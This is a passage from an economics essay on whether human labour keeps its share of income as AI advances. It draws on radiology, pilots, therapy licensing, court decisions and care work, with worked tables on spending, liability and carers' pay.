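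Soft drinks are a smaller example. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent as rivals invented new drinks. If 7Up had been its only rival, a much larger supply of 7Up would have made Coke more valuable by comparison.

In the formula, new inventions raise the ceiling on what machine-made goods can provide. The table compares a fixed ceiling of 10 with one that rises in proportion to K. Each person still consumes one unit of human services.

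| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labour's share of spending, fixed ceiling | Labour's share of spending, rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

People's taste for human services is the same in both columns. Labour's share ends near 100 per cent or near zero depending on whether machines keep producing new kinds of products, and advanced AI would do much of the inventing.

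Human work would also have to compete with other scarce things, such as land, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products, which may all take a growing share of income. Trammell notes that mining alone accounts for 1.2 per cent of American output, compared with 1.1 per cent for arts, entertainment and recreation, and that wages in those industries come to less than 0.6 per cent. Spending on contests such as lawsuits, marketing and war may also persist, because each side needs to outspend the other however much it already has.

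People's time is also limited. Trammell changes the formula so that L is the fraction of time a person spends on human services, which are worth 1 per unit of time. The rest goes to machine-made experiences worth N(1 − e^(−K)) per unit of time, where N measures their quality. Once this value exceeds 1, the person spends no time on human services, even free ones. For example, someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't ride with a human driver just because the ride is free.

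The argument about time works well for concerts, dinners and guided walks, which take up the customer's evening, but much less well for childcare, which gives parents time back. Parents decide whether to pay for a human carer based on the price and what they think is right for the child, and better films will not make the carer less useful to them.

Trammell also doubts Imas's prediction that rivalry will support human work. Rich people often compete by owning things that make money, such as sports teams, media companies or rocket manufacturers. Over time, wealth will concentrate among those who prefer to compete by investing, because they spend less of it. Once machines can build machines, two such people could in principle push labour's share of income towards zero by themselves.

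He accepts some exceptions. More people pay to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger computers, and research may never produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi. His forecast is about labour's share of income, and wages could rise even if that share fell.

### What richer households buy

Both sides rely on the same research. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018) combined American household spending from 1980 to 2015 with records of how much of each product's price ends up as wages, including wages at every supplier. The share of spending that ended up as wages was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th income percentile than for those at the 10th. As the country gets richer, this pattern should raise labour's share of income.

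Labour's share nevertheless fell by 5.3 points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.35, which means firms shift spending from workers to machines when machines get cheaper. Until the early 1980s, rising incomes offset this shift. Equipment prices then began to fall much faster, and firms replaced labour more quickly than richer households increased demand for it.

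Imas concludes from this that growth moves spending towards labour-intensive services even while labour's total share falls. He predicts only that spending and jobs in rich countries will move into the relational sector and that the sector will stay a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share will rise or hold steady. Trammell concludes from the same data that technology has lowered labour's share by more than the shift in spending has raised it. In a comment on Imas's essay, he argues that the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to the future. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent more on human performers than poorer people have, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on performers.

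Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong comparison, because many ordinary jobs contain a part that customers want a person to do. Doctors, for example, talk to patients, but they also fill in insurance forms and call drug companies. If software did everything else and patients still paid extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support them, Imas would count medicine as relational. By his count, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

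Hubmer's data measure how much labour went into a product, whatever the reason, so they can't show how much of that work is relational in Imas's sense. A university degree has a high labour content, but students may be paying for teaching that only people have been able to provide so far. If AI taught as well, part of that labour content, which now appears to support Imas's argument, would disappear. The effect of income is also modest. A household at the 90th percentile has several times the income of one at the 10th, but the labour content of its spending is only 6 to 8 points higher.

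Imas accepts that the necessary data don't exist. He proposes asking customers what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and for the same service with one task left to a person. Until someone does this for medicine, teaching and care, the 50 million is better read as the number of people whose jobs might contain a relational part.

### Which jobs this covers

Customers' preference for people is clearest when they want a particular person, as in sport, live music and art by a known artist. A machine can't replace these people, because customers are paying for who they are. These jobs are a small part of the economy, and a few stars earn much of the money.

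Childcare, therapy, religious work, teaching and the bedside part of medicine employ far more people. The public strongly objects to automating some of these jobs, and richer households spend more on several of them. It is less certain that customers will keep paying extra once a good machine is much cheaper. Even a lasting preference for people would not guarantee good pay. If customers will accept any person, displaced office workers can compete for the work unless it requires training or a licence. But a therapist has no direct competitor for a patient who wants to stay with them after two years of weekly sessions. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, a study of American wages and hours from 1980 to 2016, found that rising incomes increased demand for both high-skilled and low-skilled workers, so the jobs that richer customers support include badly paid ones.

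Customers' preference for a person hardly helps workers they never meet, such as claims processors, most programmers and radiologists who read routine scans. People resist AI in such work mostly because they doubt its competence, and better AI removes that doubt.

Customers value most human oversight of AI only for its results. A company that buys software wants it to work, and if a machine finds more faults than a human checker, few buyers will pay extra for the human. Imas expects jobs monitoring AI systems to be temporary, and the lasting jobs to be those in which the person is part of the product.

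Many people object to AI that hires, grades or investigates without human review. But it is the applicants, students and suspects who want a human involved, while the employer, school or bank pays the reviewer. A family that wants a human nanny can hire one, whereas a job applicant who wants a human to read her application has to rely on the employer choosing to pay for it or on a law requiring it.

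## Work that law and liability keep for people

A reserved role is one that law, licensing or liability keeps for a person even where a machine could fill it. Airline passengers who would happily fly with one pilot, for example, still have to pay for two. Some rules set out who may do the work, such as the US federal regulation requiring physicians who interpret mammograms to hold a state medical licence (eCFR, *§ 900.12 Quality standards*). An insurer can have much the same effect without a statute by refusing to pay for mistakes that software makes on its own. Legislators can also require a human decision because voters dislike having a machine make it, however good the machine is.

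### Two pilots on every flight

European rules require at least two pilots on large aeroplanes in commercial service. According to a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise, the long level part of a flight, while the other sleeps.

EASA examined whether flying with one pilot awake could be as safe as flying with two. It concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it was. The lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, would have nobody to cross-check each action, and would sometimes need the toilet. The second pilot might be too groggy after being woken to take over quickly. A second pilot who is awake therefore adds safety by catching mistakes and being ready to take over. EASA found that evidence of equal safety was missing, not that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous.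 Under the rule, whoever wants to remove a person has to supply that evidence.

The law requires two hours of pilots' time for each hour of flight, however good the autopilot becomes, which makes flying a stagnant activity in Baumol's terms. If pilots' pay doubles after inflation, the cost of pilots for each flight doubles too.

Passengers barely notice the cost of pilots because so many of them share it. If two pilots together cost £400 an hour, that comes to about £2.20 per passenger for each hour of flight with 180 on board, and £8 with 50. An airline can also raise its output per pilot by buying bigger aircraft. It can't do the same with cabin crew, because European and American rules require one for every 50 seats. The cost of a reserved role therefore depends heavily on what the rule ties the person's time to, such as each flight or a number of seats.

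### Radiologists after a decade of AI

US rules keep a doctor involved in each radiology scan but don't set how long the doctor must spend on it. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, allows some software to work without a doctor. Makers of such software must show that it will reject any scan it can't read competently, such as a blurry one, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Makers of software that only assists a doctor have to meet a much lower standard.

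The number of radiologists has grown since AI began reading scans, but only slightly faster than the population. The number enrolled with Medicare rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 11.1 practising radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022. Hospitals need more radiologists. Of 7,469 radiology jobs advertised in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

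Headline figures overstate the rise in radiologists' pay. The medical website Medscape put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, but its survey included only about 177 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. A larger survey, by the doctors' network Doximity, found a rise of 6.6 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Mousa reports an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the gain after inflation was only about 9 per cent.

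Licensing limits who can respond to the shortage. A new radiologist needs five or six years of specialist training after medical school, so a displaced programmer can't take one of those 1,470 jobs. Extra spending therefore goes to people who are already qualified, as it did in the town whose newcomers couldn't teach. Training posts grew by about a third between 2010 and 2025, but the American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists quitting each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, and that imaging has grown faster than the workforce.

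Cheaper and faster scanning is one reason for that growth. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98 per cent more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Scans per insured American patient rose 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists were laid off. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of scans per radiologist keeps rising while the payment for each falls. Radiologists' incomes have grown because they read more scans, whereas the incomes of Baumol's musicians grew because concerts became more expensive.

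Radiologists have kept their jobs so far for reasons other than the law. For most of the decade the software wasn't good enough to replace them. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from around 2000, in which clinics that bought an early detection program carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancers. Reading scans also took up only 36 per cent of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals, although one of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work from home and do little else.

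A rule that reserves work for people costs almost nothing while machines do the work badly, but it begins to cost something when they improve, just as Caplan's hypothetical rent cap did once market rents reached it. Rules that reserve medical screening for people may now have reached that point. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. He wanted to save money on doctors who had become more expensive. Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health service, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

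### Therapy by licence

Illinois restricts AI in therapy more than any rule restricts it in radiology. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for bookings, billing and notes, but must keep "full responsibility" for what it produces. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions, though it may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

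The Act leaves therapists little room to become more productive. A therapist who works 35 hours a week and spends 25 of them with clients could see at most 40 per cent more clients if software did everything else. After that one-off gain, the price of an hour's therapy would follow therapists' pay. The Act gives patients a trained person who is accountable for their treatment, but it disadvantages people who can't find or afford a therapist and might have accepted a machine.

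Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). The states mostly rely on their existing power to license mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). These laws fit the moral objections to automating therapists that Friis and Riley found. But California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026), and Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are software and protect users' private information, according to Quartz.

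The bans have a large gap. Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Newsday reports that many of the state laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their makers don't market them as therapy. The makers of some specialised apps have blocked users in states with bans, while others are waiting for the law to become clearer. A therapist in Chicago therefore can't give a client a supervised chatbot designed for therapy, but the client can still describe a panic attack to a general one. If therapy becomes more expensive while general chatbots become cheaper and better, many people will probably use the chatbots, and the bans will protect fewer people each year.

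### The right to a human decision

A defendant's interest in having a human judge differs from a patient's interest in having a human radiologist. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. EU legislators wrote in the preamble to the 2024 AI Act that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

Human judges can be worth keeping even if they are no more accurate than software. A tenant facing eviction can put her side to someone who can be moved by it, and who must give reasons and answer to a higher court. Software could also take submissions, give reasons and allow appeals, perhaps faster and more consistently, but the losing party may not accept that it had the authority to decide. This acceptance matters because courts depend on people obeying judgments they dislike, but nobody has a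 good way to price it.

A role reserved for people can become scarce without becoming better paid. Governments decide how many judges to appoint and what to pay them, for example, so a surge in lawsuits lengthens the queue without raising their salaries. AI could plausibly cause such a surge by making claims cheap to draft. Restrepo counts judges' work as supplementary, so a longer queue need not slow the economy, but litigants would still face months of waiting.

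Lawmakers have tended to reserve only some decisions by officials and companies for people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, they can still ask for a person to intervene. In the United States, several states now require human oversight when a health insurer uses AI and refuses a claim or a request to approve treatment, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026). Limiting the requirement to refusals keeps labour costs down. If an insurer approves 90 of every 100 requests, people need to review only ten, and patients whose requests were approved have nothing to appeal.

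An insurer can still satisfy such a law by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in 2023, when it ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. By that reasoning, a bank can't avoid the rule on automated decisions just by putting a person at the end of the process.

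### Someone to hold responsible

Critics see reserved roles as a way for professions to keep out competition. One stated aim of the Illinois law supports this view. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes a statement that the law was also designed for "protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers, although the Act's purpose clause mentions only protecting people who seek therapy. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment.

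The opposing view is that the person's accountability is part of what the customer buys. Rad AI's *If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?* describes radiology as "ownership of the finding" and of everything that follows from it. Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it has a commercial reason to want them to stay. Insurers have no such reason, but Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a policy with a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a faulty program can harm many more patients at once than a careless doctor can.

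A rough formula separates what the signer is paid for:

price of a signature = wt + pD

Here w is the signer's hourly pay, t is the time spent on each case, p is the chance that signing leads to a successful claim, and D is the cost of that claim. Pay of $571,000 over 2,000 hours comes to about $285 an hour. For illustration, the table uses a rate of one claim per 50,000 scans and a cost of $500,000 per claim, which adds $10 to the cost of each signature.

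| Time per scan | Cost of the doctor's time | Cost of liability | Price of a signature | Liability taken on per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $48 | $10 | $58 | $60 |
| 4 minutes | $19 | $10 | $29 | $150 |
| 1 minute | $5 | $10 | $15 | $600 |
| 15 seconds | $1 | $10 | $11 | $2,400 |

Cost disease affects only the part of the price that pays for the doctor's time, and only while the doctor keeps spending the same time on each scan. At 15 seconds a scan, nearly all of the price is for liability, so the doctor is mainly paid to act as an insurer. A company could sell that insurance without employing the doctor. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a physician, already does something close to this. It promises to reimburse clinics for damage caused by the program's errors if they have used it as the FDA's label prescribes.

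People want more from accountability than compensation. A doctor who makes a mistake can also explain it to the patient, testify about it and lose the right to practise. A company that has paid a claim may carry on as before, and its regulator may not notice a pattern for years. So the argument for keeping a person is stronger where an injured party needs an explanation or someone to blame than where money would put things right.

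One way to judge a rule is to ask what evidence would be enough to lift it. EASA has named the problems that manufacturers would have to solve, and the FDA has a route for software that works alone. But in Illinois, a chatbot that outperformed therapists in every trial still could not legally work as a therapist until the legislature changed the law. That makes the Illinois rule harder to defend as a safety measure, although legislators could reasonably answer that such trials hardly exist yet and that they can amend the Act once they do.

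Whatever the motive, the effect on pay is similar. If nobody may lawfully use compute to do a job, pay for that job can stay above the compute-equivalent wage for as long as the rule lasts. But customers can still go without the service, which limits how far its price can rise. Many people with depression never see a therapist, for example, although airlines can't fly without pilots.

### How reserved roles erode

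A rule that requires a person's signature usually stays in force after software takes over much of the work. Chang used to read between 150 and 200 scans in a night shift, or one every three to four minutes if the shift lasted ten hours. With software drafting the reports, the same doctor could sign several times as many without breaking any rule. The person signing would contribute less to each decision and might create a false sense of security. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast screening specialists who saw computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts caught 68 per cent. Many of those who saw prompts seemed to take the absence of one as a sign that the film was clear.

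The signer's liability doesn't shrink in the same way. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Few people would take such a job without high pay or an employer's promise to cover claims against them.

Breast screening in Europe shows the next step, where AI does part of the work without a person. Screening programmes there have two radiologists read each mammogram, although around 97 per cent turn out normal. The Berlin company Vara has supplied AI to the German programme since 2019, with a radiologist responsible for each case. In September 2026 Vara received a European certificate for its AI to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast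 AI* (Constantin, 2026). Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist.

Double reading takes 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women. If the software cleared 600 of the women and one radiologist read each remaining mammogram, 400 readings would be left. The certificate allows Vara to sell this product in the EU, but it doesn't oblige any screening programme to change its rules on readers. Constantin also points out that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software. In that study of 461,818 women, AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, against 5.7 with ordinary double reading, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). The result is encouraging, but radiologists were still involved.

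Vara's safeguard creates a new need for people, because its monitoring system can stop the software at any site where the safety measures drift outside set limits and send every mammogram back to radiologists. The site must then find enough radiologists to read them, and a programme that had used the savings to cut its staff by three-quarters would have too few.

Erosion can reduce pay as well as hours. Many American breast radiologists are now paid by the amount of work they do. Wendie Berg, a leading researcher in the specialty, has suggested that this and autonomous AI together may bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" (*Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Normal mammograms are quick to read, and a radiologist who lost them would have fewer, harder cases. Unless the payment for a hard case rose, the most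 expert part of the job would pay less per hour than the routine part used to.

Regulators can also abolish a reserved role. Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and fuel from a third seat. Aircraft makers automated most of those tasks, unions fought to keep the position, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. The job has since almost vanished from passenger flying.

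Employers save more by removing a role when the gap between the cost of the person and the cost of the machine is wider, and when there is more work to do. As compute gets cheaper and pay in reserved roles rises, employers like Katz will have more reason to lobby for repeal, and professions will have more to lose. EASA has already described a cockpit that might reopen the question of whether to require a second pilot. It would lighten the workload and detect when a pilot is drowsy or incapacitated, and manufacturers would first have to prove its safety benefit on flights with two pilots.

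## Why care costs rise while carers stay poorly paid

In most forecasts of an automated economy, people still do the nursing, long-term care and childcare, and this work already employs a growing share of the workforce. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. By September 2025 the sector was approaching 14 to 15 per cent of all jobs.

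Carers can stay poorly paid even when a shortage should let them ask for more money. In Japan, care employers make about twice as many job offers per applicant as employers in general. Yet *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that care workers there earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7 per cent above the average minimum wage.

Care is expensive mainly because it takes so many hours. Someone who needs a carer present day and night uses 168 hours of work a week. At £12 an hour, that costs about £105,000 a year, shared among just over four full-time carers who earn about £25,000 each. Spending can also grow much faster than pay. If an ageing country needs 3 per cent more hours of care each year and carers' pay rises 1 per cent a year, spending more than doubles in 20 years, while pay rises 22 per cent.

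### Care spending and wages

Long-term care, which is help with daily life for people who are old, ill or disabled, closely fits Baumol's description of a stagnant service. Hospital treatment fits less well because scanners and new drugs have changed it more. In 2006 a Swiss government commission accepted that Baumol's cost disease raised the cost of long-term care, but not of other medicine.

Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024), in *Baumol’s Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care*, tested that view on data from 23 OECD countries between 1971 and 2019. They compared the yearly growth of care spending with the gap between growth in pay per worker and growth in output per worker across the whole economy. When that gap was one percentage point wider, spending grew about 0.7 points faster on acute care (all health care except long-term care) and about 0.9 points faster on long-term care. They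 present these figures as correlations and don't claim to have shown a cause.

So the cost disease seems to affect hospitals too. It may affect long-term care more, but that is less certain. Celebi and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of care in their basic models. They found a clear difference when they compared averages across more than a thousand regressions for each kind of care. But those regressions all reused the same data, so counting each one as a separate observation makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

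Their measure also fits awkwardly with Baumol's theory. After inflation, the gap between pay growth and productivity growth equals the growth of labour's share of income. In Baumol's own model workers receive all the income, so the gap would be zero however severe the cost disease became. Celebi and colleagues found that care spending rises faster when wages take a growing share of national income, as one would expect of a service that consists mostly of labour. If AI reduced labour's share year after year, their estimates would point to slower growth in care spending.

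The price of childcare depends on how many children one adult can safely look after. If the limit is four toddlers, each family has to cover at least a quarter of a carer's pay, before rent and heating. A parent who earns the same as the carer will spend at least a quarter of her pay on childcare, however cheap cars and software become. If AI reduces the parent's pay but not the carer's, that share will rise.

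### What machines can do in a care job

Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, estimated that robots could take over 62 per cent of the time that hospital nurses spend directly on patients. They listed 26 nursing tasks for which someone had described a robot, then added up how long nurses in six Chinese hospitals spent on those tasks in 2016. Only 16 per cent of the robots were in use, and 72 per cent were still designs. The two most time-consuming tasks were ward rounds and psychological support, for which the existence of a robot is weak evidence that it can replace a nurse. The estimate is better read as a measure of what engineers have attempted. Going through a care job task by task suggests that robots could take over less of the work.

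Software has made the most progress on record-keeping. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) followed 52 nurses in 14 German care homes through whole morning shifts, before and about eight weeks after they began dictating notes to a phone app. The nurses spent 15 minutes less per shift on documentation, a fall of 28 per cent. The observers worked for the company that makes the app, and the study had no comparison group.

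Those figures imply that the nurses had been spending about 54 minutes a shift on records, or 11 per cent of an eight-hour day. Schwabe and colleagues cite earlier research that found a usual share of about 30 per cent. If their own measurements are typical, software that did all the paperwork would free less than an hour of each nurse's shift.

Time saved on notes doesn't necessarily mean more patients get care. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted AI note-takers spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of appointments. They saw only about half an extra patient a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Peek, Woodward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save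 time?* that much of the evidence for such tools comes from weakly designed studies.

Scheduling is also office work. Spearing and Gutacker's *Automation of health and social care* classifies sorting appointments as a routine task, meaning someone could write down instructions for it. Giving an injection is not routine, because a nurse judges how hard to push the needle from the feel of the patient's arm and couldn't explain exactly how they do it.

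Machines replace a carer's presence most directly in monitoring. Sensors can alert staff when a resident leaves her bed or falls, so they don't have to keep checking on her. Monitoring sensors were the most common care robots in Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 15 per cent of homes had them. In a government survey, 32 per cent of the workers who had used them said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

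Lifting is hard on carers' backs, and Japanese carers do it about 40 times a day. In November 2026 a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), described a robot called AIREC moving a 15-kilogram dummy from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The robot's shoulders are still too weak to lift most adults. A prototype at a Beijing competition moved a grown man and can carry up to 90 kilograms, according to 北京日报's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活* (2026). Japanese engineers had already shown a robot lifting a patient in 2011, so a demonstration may come many years before ordinary use.

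Robots are improving quickly at housework, but from a low base. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that they finished 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. A carer who had to check every bed and remake nearly half of them would save little time.

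Washing someone combines the difficulties of lifting and touch, and a mistake can hurt or humiliate them. Only 3 per cent of the Japanese homes had a bathing robot in 2017. Eggleston and colleagues note that nursing staff tend to welcome machines that lift or fetch, but object to machines that bathe, feed or comfort people.

Conversation is easier for a machine to attempt, but residents don't always want it from one. Li (2026), in *Successful robot trial of smart eldercare*, reports that a Beijing care centre bought a life-size humanoid of the Song dynasty poet Su Dongpo for more than 600,000 yuan. The robot could recite verse and joke about food, but the centre withdrew it within days because almost nobody used it.

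A simpler machine has done better. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), Inoue, Kono and colleagues gave residents of Japanese dementia homes an hour with PARO, a robotic baby seal, either once or three times a week. After a month, staff in the homes with more sessions reported a lighter burden from residents' behaviour, though the behaviour showed no statistically significant improvement. The trial had only 85 participants, because Covid cut it short, and no group went without the seal. It suggests that a robot can keep people occupied for an hour while staff do something else.

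A carer's presence is the hardest part of the job to define. Donna Logan, an 81-year-old in Ohio, has a carer who helps with laundry and housekeeping and drives her to the doctor. She says in The Gilmer Mirror's *Some states raise pay for home caregivers as shortage looms* (2026) that she does most things herself, but the weekly visit gives her confidence. Machines may eventually do the laundry and the driving, but her confidence may depend on a person noticing how she is.

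### What robots changed in Japanese nursing homes

Japan offers the best evidence on what happens when care homes automate, because its government has paid them to do it. From 2015, prefectures introduced subsidies for care robots at different times and on different scales. A home can't choose its prefecture's subsidy, so Eggleston and colleagues used these differences to estimate how robots affected staffing in 857 nursing homes in 2017.

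Robots increased the number of staff. Homes that adopted them because of the subsidies had about 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses than they would otherwise have had, and were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8 per cent more staff than homes without them. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes struggling to hire were more likely to buy robots, which would hide part of the effect. The gap between the two estimates is still a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

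All the extra staff were on flexible contracts, often part-time and with fewer benefits. The average home had 42 care workers. About 12 were on such contracts, and robots roughly doubled that number. Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents the result as robots boosting employment without displacing workers. But the survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time ones would appear to have added staff.

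Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed a separate group of homes from 2020 to 2022 and found a much smaller change in the same direction. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3 per cent more carers, or 1.2 people. Homes that adopted more robots also had fewer bed sores and restrained residents less often, though those with mobility robots had more falls. Staff spent more of their effort on what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks.

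None of this reduced the labour needed for care the way machines reduced the labour needed to make cars. The homes used the time that robots saved to give residents more attention, which benefits residents but doesn't reduce the hours of work per bed. Carers in homes with robots didn't earn noticeably more than carers elsewhere. The Japanese government sets the price of long-term care and the homes are nearly full, so a home can't charge more for better service.

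Some carers expect robots to bring more work. One nursing assistant interviewed for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* already looked after seven or eight people, was sure that managers would assign more once robots arrived, and wanted to know what would happen to pay.

### Why the pay stays low

Care workers leave for better pay elsewhere, just as Baumol's musicians could. According to Tanner's *Elderly Paying the Price for America's Home Care Workers Leaving*, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found that fewer than half of direct care workers were still in long-term care a year later. Home care workers who moved to other industries gained nearly $3 an hour. But employers often can't match those offers because their income comes from public budgets.

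Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, covers nearly 70 per cent of the country's spending on home care. If it pays an agency a fixed amount for an hour's visit, the agency can't pass on the cost of a wage rise. Tanner reports that federal cuts to the whole of Medicaid could reach $911 billion over a decade. In England, Spearing and Gutacker warn that rising spending on health and care leaves less money for schools, the police and the armed forces. Baumol argued that a richer country could afford all of these, but it would still have to raise the taxes to pay for them.

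When a budget doesn't rise with wages, the cost disease reduces the amount of care. In a survey that Tanner cites, 89 per cent of local agencies for older Americans said staff shortages had reduced visits for some clients, and 81 per cent said some clients were going without essential services. These agencies depend on public money and have reason to stress the shortage, but the figures fit a market in which the price can't rise to attract more workers.

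Home care is also easy to enter. A home care assistant can often start after a short course, while a nurse needs years of training and a licence. Helland and Tabarrok's distinction between hospitals and bus companies therefore applies within care work too, because hospitals, unlike care agencies, have to pay enough to attract people who could have become engineers.

Families limit the price of care because they can do the work themselves. A daughter who takes home £14 an hour loses money if she pays a carer £16 an hour to sit with her father while she works. She may still do it because she likes her job or can't lift him, but many people in her position will cut their hours instead. Her wage therefore limits what she will pay for care, and if AI lowers her wage, that limit falls too.

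Carers' bargaining position is weak too. Home care workers usually work alone in private houses, which makes it hard to organise, and many are reluctant to strike when the person they care for can't get out of bed. A new American rule that takes effect in January 2027 may weaken them further. In *A New Federal Rule Will Further Undercut Home Care Workers' Labor Rights*, Devine (2026) argues that it will make it easier for employers to misclassify home care workers as independent contractors, who don't have employees' rights to a minimum wage and overtime pay. Devine writes for PHI, a group that campaigns for care workers.

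Governments can raise carers' pay, and several American states have done so for home carers. Krista Ruffini of Brookings told Tanner that Illinois increased employment in residential care by linking payments to staffing levels. She also suggested requiring providers to spend part of their Medicaid income on wages.

### If office workers arrive, or incomes surge

In the town with two jobs, pay collapsed when displaced office workers became teachers. Care differs because many posts are empty and pay is already close to the legal minimum. Suppose the minimum wage is £12 an hour and a council has money for 1,000 carers at £13, but only 800 people want the job at that rate. Then 300 office workers lose their jobs and apply.

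| | Carers at work | Hourly pay | Applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | £13 | 0 |
| 300 newcomers, same pay | 1,000 | £13 | 100 |
| 300 newcomers, pay cut to the minimum | 1,083 | £12 | 17 |
| 300 newcomers, minimum pay, budget cut by a fifth | 866 | £12 | 234 |
| No newcomers, budget up by half and all spent on pay | 800 | £24 | 0 |
| 300 newcomers, budget up by half and all spent on pay | 1,100 | £18 | 0 |

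If the budget stays the same, the newcomers allow people who need care to get up to a third more of it. Existing carers lose at most a pound an hour, but they also become easier to replace, so a care home that used to tolerate requests for better shifts may stop doing so.

The council's budget matters more than the number of newcomers. Where taxes or insurance contributions on wages fund care, mass job losses would shrink that funding just as more people wanted care jobs. The outcome in the fourth row would then be more likely than the one in the second, unless governments taxed the owners of AI systems instead.

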